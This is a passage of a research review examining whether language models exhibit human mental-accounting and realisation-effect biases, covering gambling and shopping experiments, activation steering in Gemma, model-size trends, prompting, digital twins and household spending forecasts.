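Suppose a user has $400 in the bank and $100 on a prepaid card that works everywhere and converts to cash without a fee. The user tells the assistant that an aluminium reel is worth exactly $40 more to them than a graphite one, whichever money pays for it. The payment system then picks the card or the bank account at random, and the assistant recommends one of the reels. The user's wealth, tastes and possessions are the same in both cases, and the random pick is unrelated to what they want.

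The experimenter would vary the price difference between the reels from, say, $20 to $60, and find the point at which the model stops recommending the better reel. If the model treats money as fungible, that point is $40 for both sources. If it is $40 for the bank account and $48 for the gift card, the label can cost the user up to $8.

Measuring the effect in dollars is more informative than counting choices. Buecheler and colleagues raised the price of a product that carried a seller's claim, or cue, until the models chose it only half the time. Six cue conditions won at least 95% of choices at equal prices and so looked equally strong, but the price increases needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Their method compares a product that has a cue with one that doesn't, whereas a payment source applies to both reels. The experimenter would therefore compare the prices at which the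 model switches reels under each payment source.

Two further versions would help to identify the cause.

| What the model knows | If it reads the label as a clue | If it labels money itself |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose to pay by gift card and gave no preferences | pays more for quality with the card | pays more for quality with the card |
| The user put a dollar value on quality, and the source is random | no difference | pays more for quality with the card |
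| The user keeps gift cards for household basics and buys treats from salary | pays less for quality with the card | still leans towards paying more with the card |

The last version is probably the most revealing, because the two explanations predict opposite responses. A model can answer the version with a stated dollar value by comparing two numbers, so a null result might only mean that an explicit instruction outweighs the label. The experimenter could replace the dollar value with a long record of the user's past purchases, identical for both sources of money. The model would then have to infer the user's tastes, but the card would add little to what the record already showed.

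## Paper losses and realised losses

Mental accounts also differ in whether they are still open. A gambler who is $100 down and still at the slot machine has a paper loss. The loss is realised when the gambler settles up and leaves, closing the account. The gambler is $100 poorer in both cases, so expected utility theory gives no reason to treat the next bet differently. But people often take more risk after a paper loss and less after a realised one, a pattern called the realisation effect.

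The usual explanation is that closing the account resets the reference point, so people judge the next outcome separately from the earlier loss. Suppose someone who has lost $100 is offered one more gamble, with a one-in-six chance of winning $100 and a five-in-six chance of losing $20. Its average payout is zero. The comparison below uses the 1992 estimates for the value function v and ignores decision weights.

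| | Refuse | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Account open | v(−100) = −129.5 | ⅙ v(0) + ⅚ v(−120) = −126.7 |
| Account closed | v(0) = 0 | ⅙ v(100) + ⅚ v(−20) = −16.6 |

With the account open, gambling is the better choice. Losing another $20 on top of $100 hurts little because the curve for losses has flattened, while a win would erase the whole loss. Loss aversion doesn't affect this choice, since λ multiplies both values in the first row. With the account closed, the $20 is a new loss on the steepest part of the curve, so the person refuses the gamble.

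This gamble is positively skewed, meaning it pairs a small chance of a large gain with a large chance of a small loss. A coin flip for $20 risks the same amount but could recover only a fifth of the loss. With the account open, the coin flip is better than refusing by only 0.3, compared with 2.8 for the skewed gamble. A subject that kept each loss separate, as Leng's models tended to do with losses spread over time, would have no open account and so no reason to chase a loss.

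### Dice, casinos and gambling websites

Earlier studies disagreed about whether losses make people bolder or more cautious. Imas (2016) argued in *The Realization Effect* that the effect depends on whether the loss has been realised or is still on paper. In the first experiment, people could stake up to $2 on each of four rolls of a die. Each roll had a one-in-six chance of paying seven times the stake, and otherwise they lost the stake. After the third roll, people in one group handed their losses to the experimenter in cash, while those in the other group only learned their balance.

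Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, repeated this with 203 people in Mannheim, using euros. They also ran two further versions with 304 people and less skewed lotteries, and reanalysed Imas's data. The table gives the average change in stake from the third roll to the fourth.

| Chance of winning, earlier result | Paper | Realised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
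| 1 in 6, loss (Imas) | +$0.23 | −$0.15 | $0.38 |
| 1 in 6, gain (Imas) | +$0.47 | −$0.08 | $0.55 |
| 1 in 6, loss | +€0.04 | −€0.12 | €0.16 |
| 1 in 6, gain | +€0.13 | −€0.09 | €0.22 |
| 1 in 2, loss | €0.00 | −€0.08 | €0.08 |
| 1 in 2, gain | −€0.11 | −€0.08 | −€0.03 |
| 5 in 6, loss | −€0.04 | −€0.09 | €0.05 |
| 5 in 6, gain | €0.00 | €0.00 | €0.00 |

For losses, the replication found less than half of the original effect, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). People became somewhat more cautious after handing over money, but those with paper losses hardly raised their stakes. Pooling the two studies gives a difference of 0.24, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. An online version, in which people closed the account by typing "closed", produced the effect with Imas's exact design, but did so unreliably after modest changes to it.

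The effect after gains seems to occur because a paper gain cushions later losses. It is harder to explain by a wish to break even. For someone who is $100 up on paper, the gamble in the example is only 0.5 worse than refusing, because losing $20 would still leave them ahead. When the account is closed, the gamble is 16.6 worse. In Mannheim, 12 people had gains small enough to lose in a single roll, and 11 of them staked no more than they had won.

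The less skewed lotteries paid 2.33 and 1.4 times the stake, which kept the average return at about 17%, and neither produced a significant effect. *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes* (2019) also found little difference between paper and realised outcomes when people mostly chose negatively skewed gambles. The theory predicts this, but the evidence for losses is limited because only 37 people had a loss in the 1-in-2 version and 70 in the 5-in-6 version. Both margins of error are wide enough to include the €0.16 from the original lottery.

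Casinos offer bigger stakes and slot machines with positively skewed payoffs. *The effect of paper outcomes versus realized outcomes on subsequent risk-taking* (Flepp, Meier and Franck, 2021) uses individual slot-machine records and treats a result as realised when the customer leaves the casino. Within a visit, customers took more risk after both losses and gains, especially large ones. They took less risk after large losses from earlier visits, while small losses and gains from earlier visits made no difference. However, the losses were not randomly assigned, and a customer who lost a lot last time may simply have less money to bet.

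In *A Clean Slate*, Zhang, Imas and Clark (2024) tried to use the effect to reduce loss chasing. They recruited 689 people who had gambled in the past year and gave each a hypothetical $10 for nine bets on a simulated gambling website. After the sixth bet, about half cashed out and moved their remaining money to a second website, while the rest saw their balance and carried on. Among people without gambling problems, cashing out lowered the next bet by about 7% of the balance compared with carrying on. The reductions of 2% among at-risk gamblers and 6% among problem gamblers were not statistically significant, but neither were the differences between the groups, so it isn't clear that the method fails for the people who need it most.

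Zhang and colleagues also describe mixed results elsewhere. Retail traders whose losses were realised involuntarily were less likely to reinvest the money, but people betting with lottery tickets chased their losses whether or not they had been realised. The effect in people therefore seems real but fragile, so a language model that doesn't show it in one set of prompts may still resemble people.

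### Wagers of 1 to 1,000 francs

Ciarán Walsh and Emilio Barkett tested the effect in language models in *Representation Without Control*. Their gambling vignettes had 11 conditions, which varied the size of an earlier gain or loss and whether it was on paper or realised. Each model had to reply with two whole numbers: a wager for the next session, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and a preferred slot-machine risk level, from 1 to 5. The 25 models gave 54,450 responses, of which 53,547 had a usable wager and 49,351 a usable risk rating.

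| Earlier outcome | Wager | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Large paper loss | higher | higher |
| Medium paper loss | no clear change | no clear change |
| Small paper loss | lower | no clear change |
| Paper gain | lower | higher |
| Medium realised loss | higher | no clear change |
| Large or extreme realised loss | higher | higher |

The baseline for paper outcomes is breaking even on paper, and the baseline for realised losses is a small realised loss. The models clearly reacted to earlier outcomes, but larger realised losses led them to bet more, whereas casino customers took less risk after a large loss on an earlier visit. Only the models' reaction to large paper losses fits the human pattern well.

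The realisation effect is a difference in wagers after a paper loss and a realised loss of the same size, so comparing each kind of loss with a separate baseline can miss it. Suppose a model wagers 200 francs after breaking even on paper and 240 after a large paper loss, but 100 after a small realised loss and 150 after a large one. Both large losses raise the wager relative to their own baselines, but the model still wagers 90 francs less when the large loss is realised, as a person would. The published results rule out a simple copy of the casino pattern, but not a pattern like this one.

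The larger number in a vignette about a larger loss could also raise the wager, whether or not the loss is final. That can't be the whole explanation, because large paper gains lowered the wager.

### Reading the status of an account inside a model

A model could also behave unlike people because it never detects the difference between an open and a closed account. To check this, Walsh and Barkett looked inside Gemma 3 4B, a small model with downloadable weights. For each piece of text, a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer. Each list defines a point in a space with one axis per number.

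If prompts about closed accounts tend to lie on one side of that space and prompts about open accounts on the other, an arrow from the open side to the closed side marks a linear direction. Walsh and Barkett built theirs by subtracting one average from another:

v_realisation = μ_closed − μ_open.

Suppose each prompt is represented by two numbers instead of thousands, and the open prompts average (2, 5) and the closed prompts (6, 2). The direction from open to closed is the difference between these averages, (4, −3), which has a length of 5. To find a new prompt's score along this direction, called its projection, we multiply the matching numbers, add the results and divide by the length. A prompt at (5, 3) scores (20 − 9)/5 = 2.2 and one at (3, 4) scores (12 − 12)/5 = 0, so the first looks more like a closed account.

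The real direction came from activations at layer 18 for 756 matched pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt described an outcome as open and the other as closed. Topics included investments, expense claims, budgets, academic results and casinos. The test was whether the closed prompt in a pair had the higher projection, which would happen half the time by chance.

| Prompts | Pairs | Average gap in projection | Closed prompt higher |
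|---|---|---|---|
| Used to build the direction | 756 | 417 | 89.2% |
| Held back for checking | 756 | 413 | 91.1% |
| Asking for a wager or an investment | 324 | 137 | 80.6% |
| New, written by DeepSeek | 28 | 444 | 92.9% |
| New, written by DeepSeek, about a wager or an investment | 12 | 123 | 75.0% |

The 91.1% on held-out prompts shows that the direction did not depend on memorising particular examples. It worked less well on prompts asking for a decision, which matter most here. In the last row, it got nine of 12 pairs right, and random guessing would do at least as well about 7% of the time. Walsh and Barkett acknowledge that the direction may track a general contrast between finished and unfinished things rather than a mental account in particular.

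*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes the general point that a model doesn't necessarily use information that can be read from its activations. In Gemma, wagers were 84 francs higher for each standard deviation increase in a prompt's projection. But when Walsh and Barkett controlled for the prompt's subject, the amounts and similar features, the difference shrank to 5 francs, which could easily be chance. Within matched pairs, the gap in projection was almost unrelated to the gap in wagers (a correlation of 0.07) or in risk ratings (0.001).

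### Steering the wager

Correlations can miss an influence, so Walsh and Barkett also steered Gemma by adding a multiple of the layer-18 direction to its activations while it produced an answer. A positive multiple should make Gemma treat the account as more closed, and a negative multiple as more open. They added the direction at the last position of the text for 648 prompts that asked for a decision, and compared each answer with the unsteered answer to the same prompt.

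| Steering | Usable pairs of answers | Mean change in wager (francs) | Mean change in risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 (more open) | 478 | +11.80 | +0.094 |
| +50 (more closed) | 476 | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| +75 | 483 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| +100 | 478 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
| +150 | 473 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

The median change in both wagers and risk ratings was zero at every setting, so a few large changes could account for the means. At −50, for example, a dozen wagers rising by 470 francs each would be enough.

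Pushing the direction either way raised the wager slightly. If the direction controlled the wager, one push should have raised it and the other lowered it, since the two pushes should move the model's representation of whether the account is closed in opposite directions. The rise looks like a general effect of disturbing the model.

The case against control is weaker for risk ratings than for wagers. Risk ratings were highest when steering made the account more open and fell steadily as it made the account more closed, which is the same direction as in people. However, they varied by only 0.17 points on a five-point scale, and without error margins it is impossible to say whether the trend is real.

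The steering may also have been too weak. If steering and projections use the same units, −50 is only about a third of the natural gap of 137 between open and closed versions of these prompts. Walsh and Barkett argue that weak steering should still produce a small reversal, but a few erratic answers could easily hide one, and −50 was the only negative setting they tried on wagers.

Their positive control adds to this doubt. A positive control tests a method on something it should affect, and here they asked Gemma to label each scenario as "realized" or "paper". Steering by +100 raised the share labelled "realized" from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering by −100 lowered it to 12.0%. Both shifts were in the expected direction, but accuracy stayed near 52%, about what guessing would achieve. Across all three settings, including no steering, Gemma correctly labelled 86% of the open accounts but only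 17% of the closed ones. If steering barely changes how Gemma labels an account, it is less surprising that steering didn't change the wager. Walsh and Barkett treat this test only as a diagnostic because it used a direction built from all the prompts, including the ones being tested, and some prompts contained the instructions twice.

Formatting failures also complicate the results, because many steered answers did not contain exactly two whole numbers. At −50, this happened for 106 of the 216 prompts written by Claude Sonnet, 70 of the 216 by Grok and 46 of the 216 by GPT-5.4, or about a third overall. Results were similar among correctly formatted answers, with a mean rise of 7.22 francs at −50 and a median of zero, but excluding the other answers could leave out those that steering affected most.

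### Directions that do move a bet

The study tested one direction at one layer and one position in a model that is small by current standards. Other work suggests that these choices matter. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), six models played a slot machine on which they lost an average of 10% of each bet. When the models could choose their stakes, the share of their balance that they bet rose by 58% after a single loss. With a fixed $10 bet, it rose by 10% because the balance had shrunk. Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to keep its first stake, and in 85% when it could choose again every round, with a $70 limit in both cases. Models can therefore chase paper losses in actual play. The games had no step that settled the loss, so they can't show whether settling it would stop the chasing.

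Lee and colleagues then compared two directions in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The first came from a statistical model that predicted how aggressively the language model was betting. The second was the language model's average activations in unusually bold rounds minus its average activations in unusually cautious ones. Adding the second direction made both models bet a larger share of their balance, and removing it made them bet less. The first had no more effect than a random direction.

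An earlier attempt to steer a single layer had failed, but steering six layers at once worked. Lee and colleagues picked the six layers with the largest effect, so the effect they report is probably somewhat exaggerated. Even so, steering a single layer may also have been too little in Walsh and Barkett's experiment.

How researchers build a direction also seems to matter. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, found that a direction based on words about risk and safety had little effect on Gemma 2 9B's choices between gambles. Positive multiples of directions fitted to the model's own preferences among gambles shifted its choices towards risk, and negative multiples shifted them away from it, a reversal that did not appear in the wagers. Walsh and Barkett's direction, like the one based on words, came from contrasting descriptions. Such directions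 can still have an effect. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that a direction marking the language of a text can switch the language a model writes in, although the best layer varies between models.

A direction in the model's activations that is built from bets will be good at changing bets, but it may have nothing to do with whether an account is open. One could test for a link by checking whether closing an account moves the activations along that direction. If it doesn't, the information about the account probably isn't affecting the decision.

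So far, the evidence supports only the conclusion that a model can register whether an account is closed without using that fact to choose its bet. The same may be true of people. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, about 64% of the gamblers who cashed out later remembered their balance correctly, compared with 38% of the others, but remembering it made no significant difference to their bets. Among those who cashed out, 112 divided their nine bets into two sessions exactly where they had changed websites. They had evidently noticed the break, but they changed their next bet no differently from anyone else.

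## How model size, instructions and assigned personas change the result

Bini and colleagues found that as language models advanced, their answers to questions about beliefs became more rational, but their answers to questions about preferences became more like human mistakes. This is surprising because newer and larger models are better at arithmetic, so one might expect them to keep fewer mental accounts.

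The study used three models from each of four families: the best large model then available (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3 70B), a smaller model of the same generation (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3 8B), and a predecessor (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2, Gemini 1.0 Pro or Llama 2 70B). GPT-3.5 Turbo came out in 2022, and the others came out in 2023 and 2024.

Every model answered each of 16 classic questions 100 times. Six questions were about preferences, such as whether to take a sure sum or a gamble. The other ten were about beliefs and had correct answers based on probability or logic. One of these tested the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of tails makes heads more likely. Bini and colleagues classed each answer as rational, human-like (the usual human departure from the rational answer) or neither.

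Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five. On the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly right on two, Gemini 1.5 Flash on five and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten. Claude 3 Opus was mostly right on eight.

The table gives the share of human-like answers to each preference question from the four large models.

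| Human tendency | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution with gains, gambling with losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Loss aversion | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Exaggerating small probabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Judging a saving against the item's price | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Preferring known odds to unknown ones | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
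| Plans that reverse as time passes | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

The question about a saving matters most for mental accounting because it adapts Tversky and Kahneman's jacket-and-calculator problem. Three of the four large models mostly gave the human answer, unlike the GPT-3.5 model that always chose to make the trip. None of Claude 3 Opus's answers was rational or human-like. If the adapted question kept the original choices, Claude 3 Opus must have chosen the trip only for the more expensive item, the reverse of what people do.

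Bini and colleagues had to put both versions in one prompt to classify a single reply this way, whereas each of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents saw only one version. The models were therefore given the same saving twice and still answered inconsistently. They may have recognised a famous problem, or followed the instruction to treat each scenario as completely separate.

### How firm the two trends are

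After adjusting for differences between model families, the large models' share of human-like answers on preferences was 27 percentage points higher than their predecessors', and their share of rational answers on beliefs was 41 points higher. Compared with smaller models of the same generation, their share of rational answers was 33 points lower on preferences and 24 points higher on beliefs. Their share of human-like answers on preferences was also 22 points higher than the smaller models', but this difference could be due to chance.

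The 27-point rise has a 95% interval from about 3 to 52 points because it is based on only six questions, and asking each one 100 times doesn't make up for having so few. The comparison by size is also uncertain, because GPT-4's size is an unofficial estimate and GPT-4o's is unknown. GPT-4o is treated as the smaller model, but it scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge.

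An answer in the human-like column can also be rational. The question about gains and losses is the 1979 pair, in which the sure amount equals the gamble's average payout. Bini and colleagues count only choosing the sure amount both times as rational. But someone who cares only about the average payout is indifferent between the two options each time, so they can give the typical human answer without violating expected utility theory.

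Six of the models could read charts, and two tasks with charts gave a similar split between the smaller and large models. The smaller models expected past movements in a random series to persist for too long, as people do. The large models forecast the next value about as well as the data allowed, but they made the same mistake when forecasting five steps ahead. When the models decided how much to invest in a share, the visually striking parts of its price chart influenced the large models more than the smaller ones.

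### Models from 2025

The trend towards human-like preferences does not seem to have continued in a simple way. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave three pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 Americans. They varied the order of the options, whether the gambles were worded as gains or losses, and whether they asked for an explanation.

The models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all trained to reason through problems, chose almost as if they were maximising the average payout. Their choices had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of a perfect maximiser. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, that correlation was below 0.5, and order and wording affected their choices. Neither group chose much like people. The closest match was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose choices had a correlation of 0.42 with people's.

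Among the models with downloadable weights, larger ones tended to be closer both to people and to the maximiser. But training for mathematical reasoning mattered more than size. For instance, the mathematical version of Qwen2.5 7B was far closer to the maximiser than the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

Much of this does not show in the fitted curves. For gambles with stated odds, GPT-5.1 and the human participants had the same fitted curvature, 0.87, and nearly the same distortion of probabilities. According to the fit, they differed in how consistently they chose the option with the higher fitted value. GPT-5.1 nearly always did, while people's choices between losses were close to random. Fitting a more standard version of prospect theory to the same human answers gave a curvature of 0.04 instead of 0.87.

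Stating the odds also made the task easier. When Ge and colleagues replaced the odds with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs, all the leading models' choices became less like the maximiser's, dramatically so for the conversational models. A model that manages someone's spending will more often have a record of past outcomes than stated probabilities.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), which covers a broader set of biases, gives less reason to trust reasoning models. It compares them with matched models that don't reason, across four families and 30 test items, and in no family was the reasoning model less biased. Most of the measured bias ran in the opposite direction to the usual human bias. Reasoning may help most with gambles, where a model can calculate the answer, but results vary even there. When Buchanan and Foster let four small models reason about portfolios, the choices generally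 became more predictable, but risk aversion did not shift in the same direction across models. Neither size nor reasoning reliably weakened the gift card effect in the shopping experiment.

### Does human feedback teach human preferences?

Bini and colleagues conjecture that the trend in preferences comes partly from training on human feedback. Training a model to give answers people like could also lead it to reproduce their preferences. For beliefs, they suggest that more data and computing power help a model reach statistically correct answers.

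Their comparison can't test this because all 12 models, including the predecessors, had feedback training. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B also had similar training data, so a difference between those two is more plausibly due to size.

Some outside evidence fits the conjecture. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compares pretrained models with their tuned versions on seven biases triggered by cues in the prompt, such as a suggested answer. Four of the five pretrained models changed their answers only 0.2% to 4% as often as their tuned versions did. But responding to a suggested answer is very different from deciding how to treat a tax refund, and a model that learns to follow hints has not necessarily learned human preferences.

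Other evidence counts against it. Itzhak and colleagues swapped the tuning data of two models and concluded that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases, with tuning playing a much smaller part. Ge and colleagues tested open models after each stage of tuning. They saw no systematic effect from training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, or from the reinforcement learning that followed. They suspect the first stage, in which a model imitates example answers.

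Memorization might explain both trends even if feedback played no part. Larger models memorize more of their training text, and textbooks give the correct answers to belief questions but mostly report what people chose on preference questions. Recall alone would then make larger models more accurate about beliefs and more human-like about preferences. The prompts were close enough to the original questions that models could have recalled them. New questions with the same structure would test this explanation.

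### Telling a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the biases. Their simplest method was to start the prompt with a sentence asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses the "expected utility" framework. Across the 12 models, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points for preferences and 3.3 for beliefs, though the second increase is only weakly significant. When the prompt told the models to be a real-world retail investor, the share of rational answers fell by 3.9 points for preferences, with no clear effect on beliefs.

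An effect of 4 points is small, given that the large models gave mostly human-like answers to at least half of the preference questions. It also seems tied to how the models described their own thinking. The rational-investor sentence made them 11.4 points more likely to label their reasoning as analytical instead of intuitive, and answers with that label were 40 points more likely to be rational. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 points, enough to account for the whole effect. However, the models had to give their choice before the label, so they may have been describing a choice they had already written down rather than the process that led to it.

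Bini and colleagues tested two longer instructions on the three questions about prospect theory. Both added material to the rational-investor sentence, and they did worse than that sentence alone.

| Added to the sentence | Change in rational answers |
|---|---|
| A four-step procedure for calculating expected utility | −10 points, could be chance |
| A summary of prospect theory, with a warning to avoid its mistakes | −29 points |

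If the models kept to the usual format, they had to write their choice before they worked through the procedure, so working through it would not have guided the choice.

Bini and colleagues attribute the failures to information overload, which may be right. But the summary of prospect theory also describes the typical human answers, and a model may copy them despite a warning at the end. In Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments, models likewise became more loss averse after reading papers that describe loss aversion as a bias. Explaining mental accounting to a model so that it will ignore mental accounts could therefore have the opposite effect.

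### Digital twins of 2,058 Americans

Researchers can also tell a model to act as a particular person. Leng's personas and the investor profiles described types of people, but Toubia and colleagues used real individuals. Each of their 2,058 participants spent almost two and a half hours in total answering 500 questions over four rounds. To create what they call a digital twin, the researchers gave a model one person's answers and had it predict that person's answers to other questions, which they had held back.

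On Thaler's four stories about Mr A and Mr B, the participants scored 72 out of 100 on average, meaning they gave the answer that fits his rules in about 2.9 of the four stories, compared with two from guessing. The twins did not predict these answers; the stories were part of the information they received, so the score does not measure whether a twin would share people's hedonic framing. The data are public, so anyone can rerun the test with the stories withheld from the twins. But the last round did not repeat the stories, so there is no record of how consistently people answer them.

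The twins were 71.7% accurate on the questions they predicted. When people answered the same questions again a few weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy. The twins were thus about 88% as accurate as the people themselves, but this ratio overstates their performance because random answers score 59.2%. A guess at a two-way choice is right half the time, and near misses on numerical questions earn partial credit. The twins scored 12.5 percentage points above random answers, which is 56% of the 22.5-point margin for people's repeated answers.

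With the same input, GPT-4.1 was only slightly more accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, at 71.0% versus 70.5%. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason first lowered its accuracy from 71.7% to 70.4%.

Two of the held-back questions concerned mental accounting. In the jacket and calculator problem, the twins, like people, were more willing to drive to another shop when the saving was a larger share of the price. In a story about sunk costs, people who had already spent money in the story said they would make more purchases than people who had not, while the twins showed the opposite pattern.

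This reversal departs from the textbook answer, which is that there should be no difference. It looks a little like the lost-ticket effect, in which people who lose a ticket become less willing to spend again. Toubia and colleagues leave the explanation to future research. A company that used these twins to forecast whether prepaid customers would keep buying would have got the direction wrong.

The twins were also too alike. In another problem, about two lotteries, every twin chose the safer option, although the people they were modeled on were divided. Giving a model a long record of someone's answers evidently does not always restore the variety it lacks by default.

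### Predicting what households do with extra income

In one *HouseholdBench* task, based on a spending survey, households say how much of an unexpected 10% rise in income they would spend or donate rather than save or put towards debts. The median household answered 5% of the gain. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicted 30% to 40%.

A forecast of 35% misses the median household by 30 percentage points, while a forecast that everyone would spend nothing misses it by 5. The survey described the rise as permanent, whereas the example prompt for the models only says that income changes "unexpectedly next year". This difference in wording doesn't explain the models' error and probably made it smaller. In standard theory, people spend most of a permanent rise and little of a temporary one, so leaving out "permanent" should have lowered the predictions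 and brought them closer to the households' answer.

The models were less clearly wrong about behaviour. The 5% is the median share people said they would spend, but studies of actual spending after one-off windfalls usually find 20% to 50%. A model trained on those studies might repeat their figures. Some households would also spend far more than the median, so the average share could be well above 5%.

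Still, the models made this kind of error on other tasks too. They overestimated household outcomes most on the tasks about policies and shocks, which include the tax rebates and stimulus payments. On the numerical tasks in that group, a conventional statistical model that Huang and colleagues trained separately on each task had 21% less error than a forecast of no reaction, compared with 14% for Claude Fable 5.1. The rebate and stimulus tasks name the source of the money but don't compare it with an equal sum from wages. They measure how well a model predicts the response to extra money, and a model could do well on them without capturing any effect of the money's label.

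### Choosing, advising and predicting

In *HouseholdBench*, Huang and colleagues tell the model that it is the head of an American household and ask how much it would spend. They then score the answer as a forecast of what a real household reported. A model could also reasonably interpret the prompt as asking what it would choose in that position or what a sensible person ought to do, and a good answer under one interpretation can be a bad answer under another.

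| Question about a $500 tax refund | What it asks for | What makes the answer good |
|---|---|---|
| You have received this refund. How much do you spend? | a choice | it would be the same for $500 from any other source |
| I have received this refund. How much should I spend? | advice | it suits the user's needs and plans |
| How much of this refund will the Garcia family spend? | a prediction | it is close to what the family spends |

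Suppose the Garcias would spend $200 of a refund but only $100 of a one-off bonus of the same size. A model that treats money as fungible should spend the same amount of each if the money were its own, but should still predict $200 and $100 for the Garcias. If a researcher tells the model to be Mrs Garcia and it answers $200 and $100, the researcher can't tell whether the model keeps mental accounts or is accurately imitating someone who does.

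The same doubt applies to the trend in preferences. The 1979 pair begins with money that "you" have been given, without saying who "you" is. A large model that takes the sure gain and then gambles over the loss may be showing its own inclination, or it may be predicting what a typical person would say. The two investor sentences in Bini and colleagues' prompts only partly settle the question. The rational-investor sentence sets a standard for choosing, and if it worked well, it would make the model's answers a worse forecast of what ordinary savers do. The retail-investor sentence is a request for imitation, but it didn't work well either. Human-like answers rose by only 1.5 points, which could be due to chance.

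A language model that makes good choices may still predict people's choices poorly. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models predicted that people would behave more rationally than they do. An assistant with that fault could manage a budget well but fail to predict that its user would spend a refund on dinner. A model's advice can also differ from its own choices, as GPT-4's did in the gambling game.

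Asking all three questions in separate conversations would show which answers the label changes. The researcher would keep the amount and the household's finances fixed, call the money either a refund or a one-off bonus, and record the gap between the two answers to each question. The prediction prompt should describe the household in the third person, so that the model has no role to play, and the researcher should compare the gap with the one in real spending. A gap in the prediction alone would suggest that the model can describe people's mental accounting without applying it to its own choices. If there were also a gap in the choice, that would suggest the model does mental accounting itself, provided the prompt makes clear that it isn't answering as someone else.
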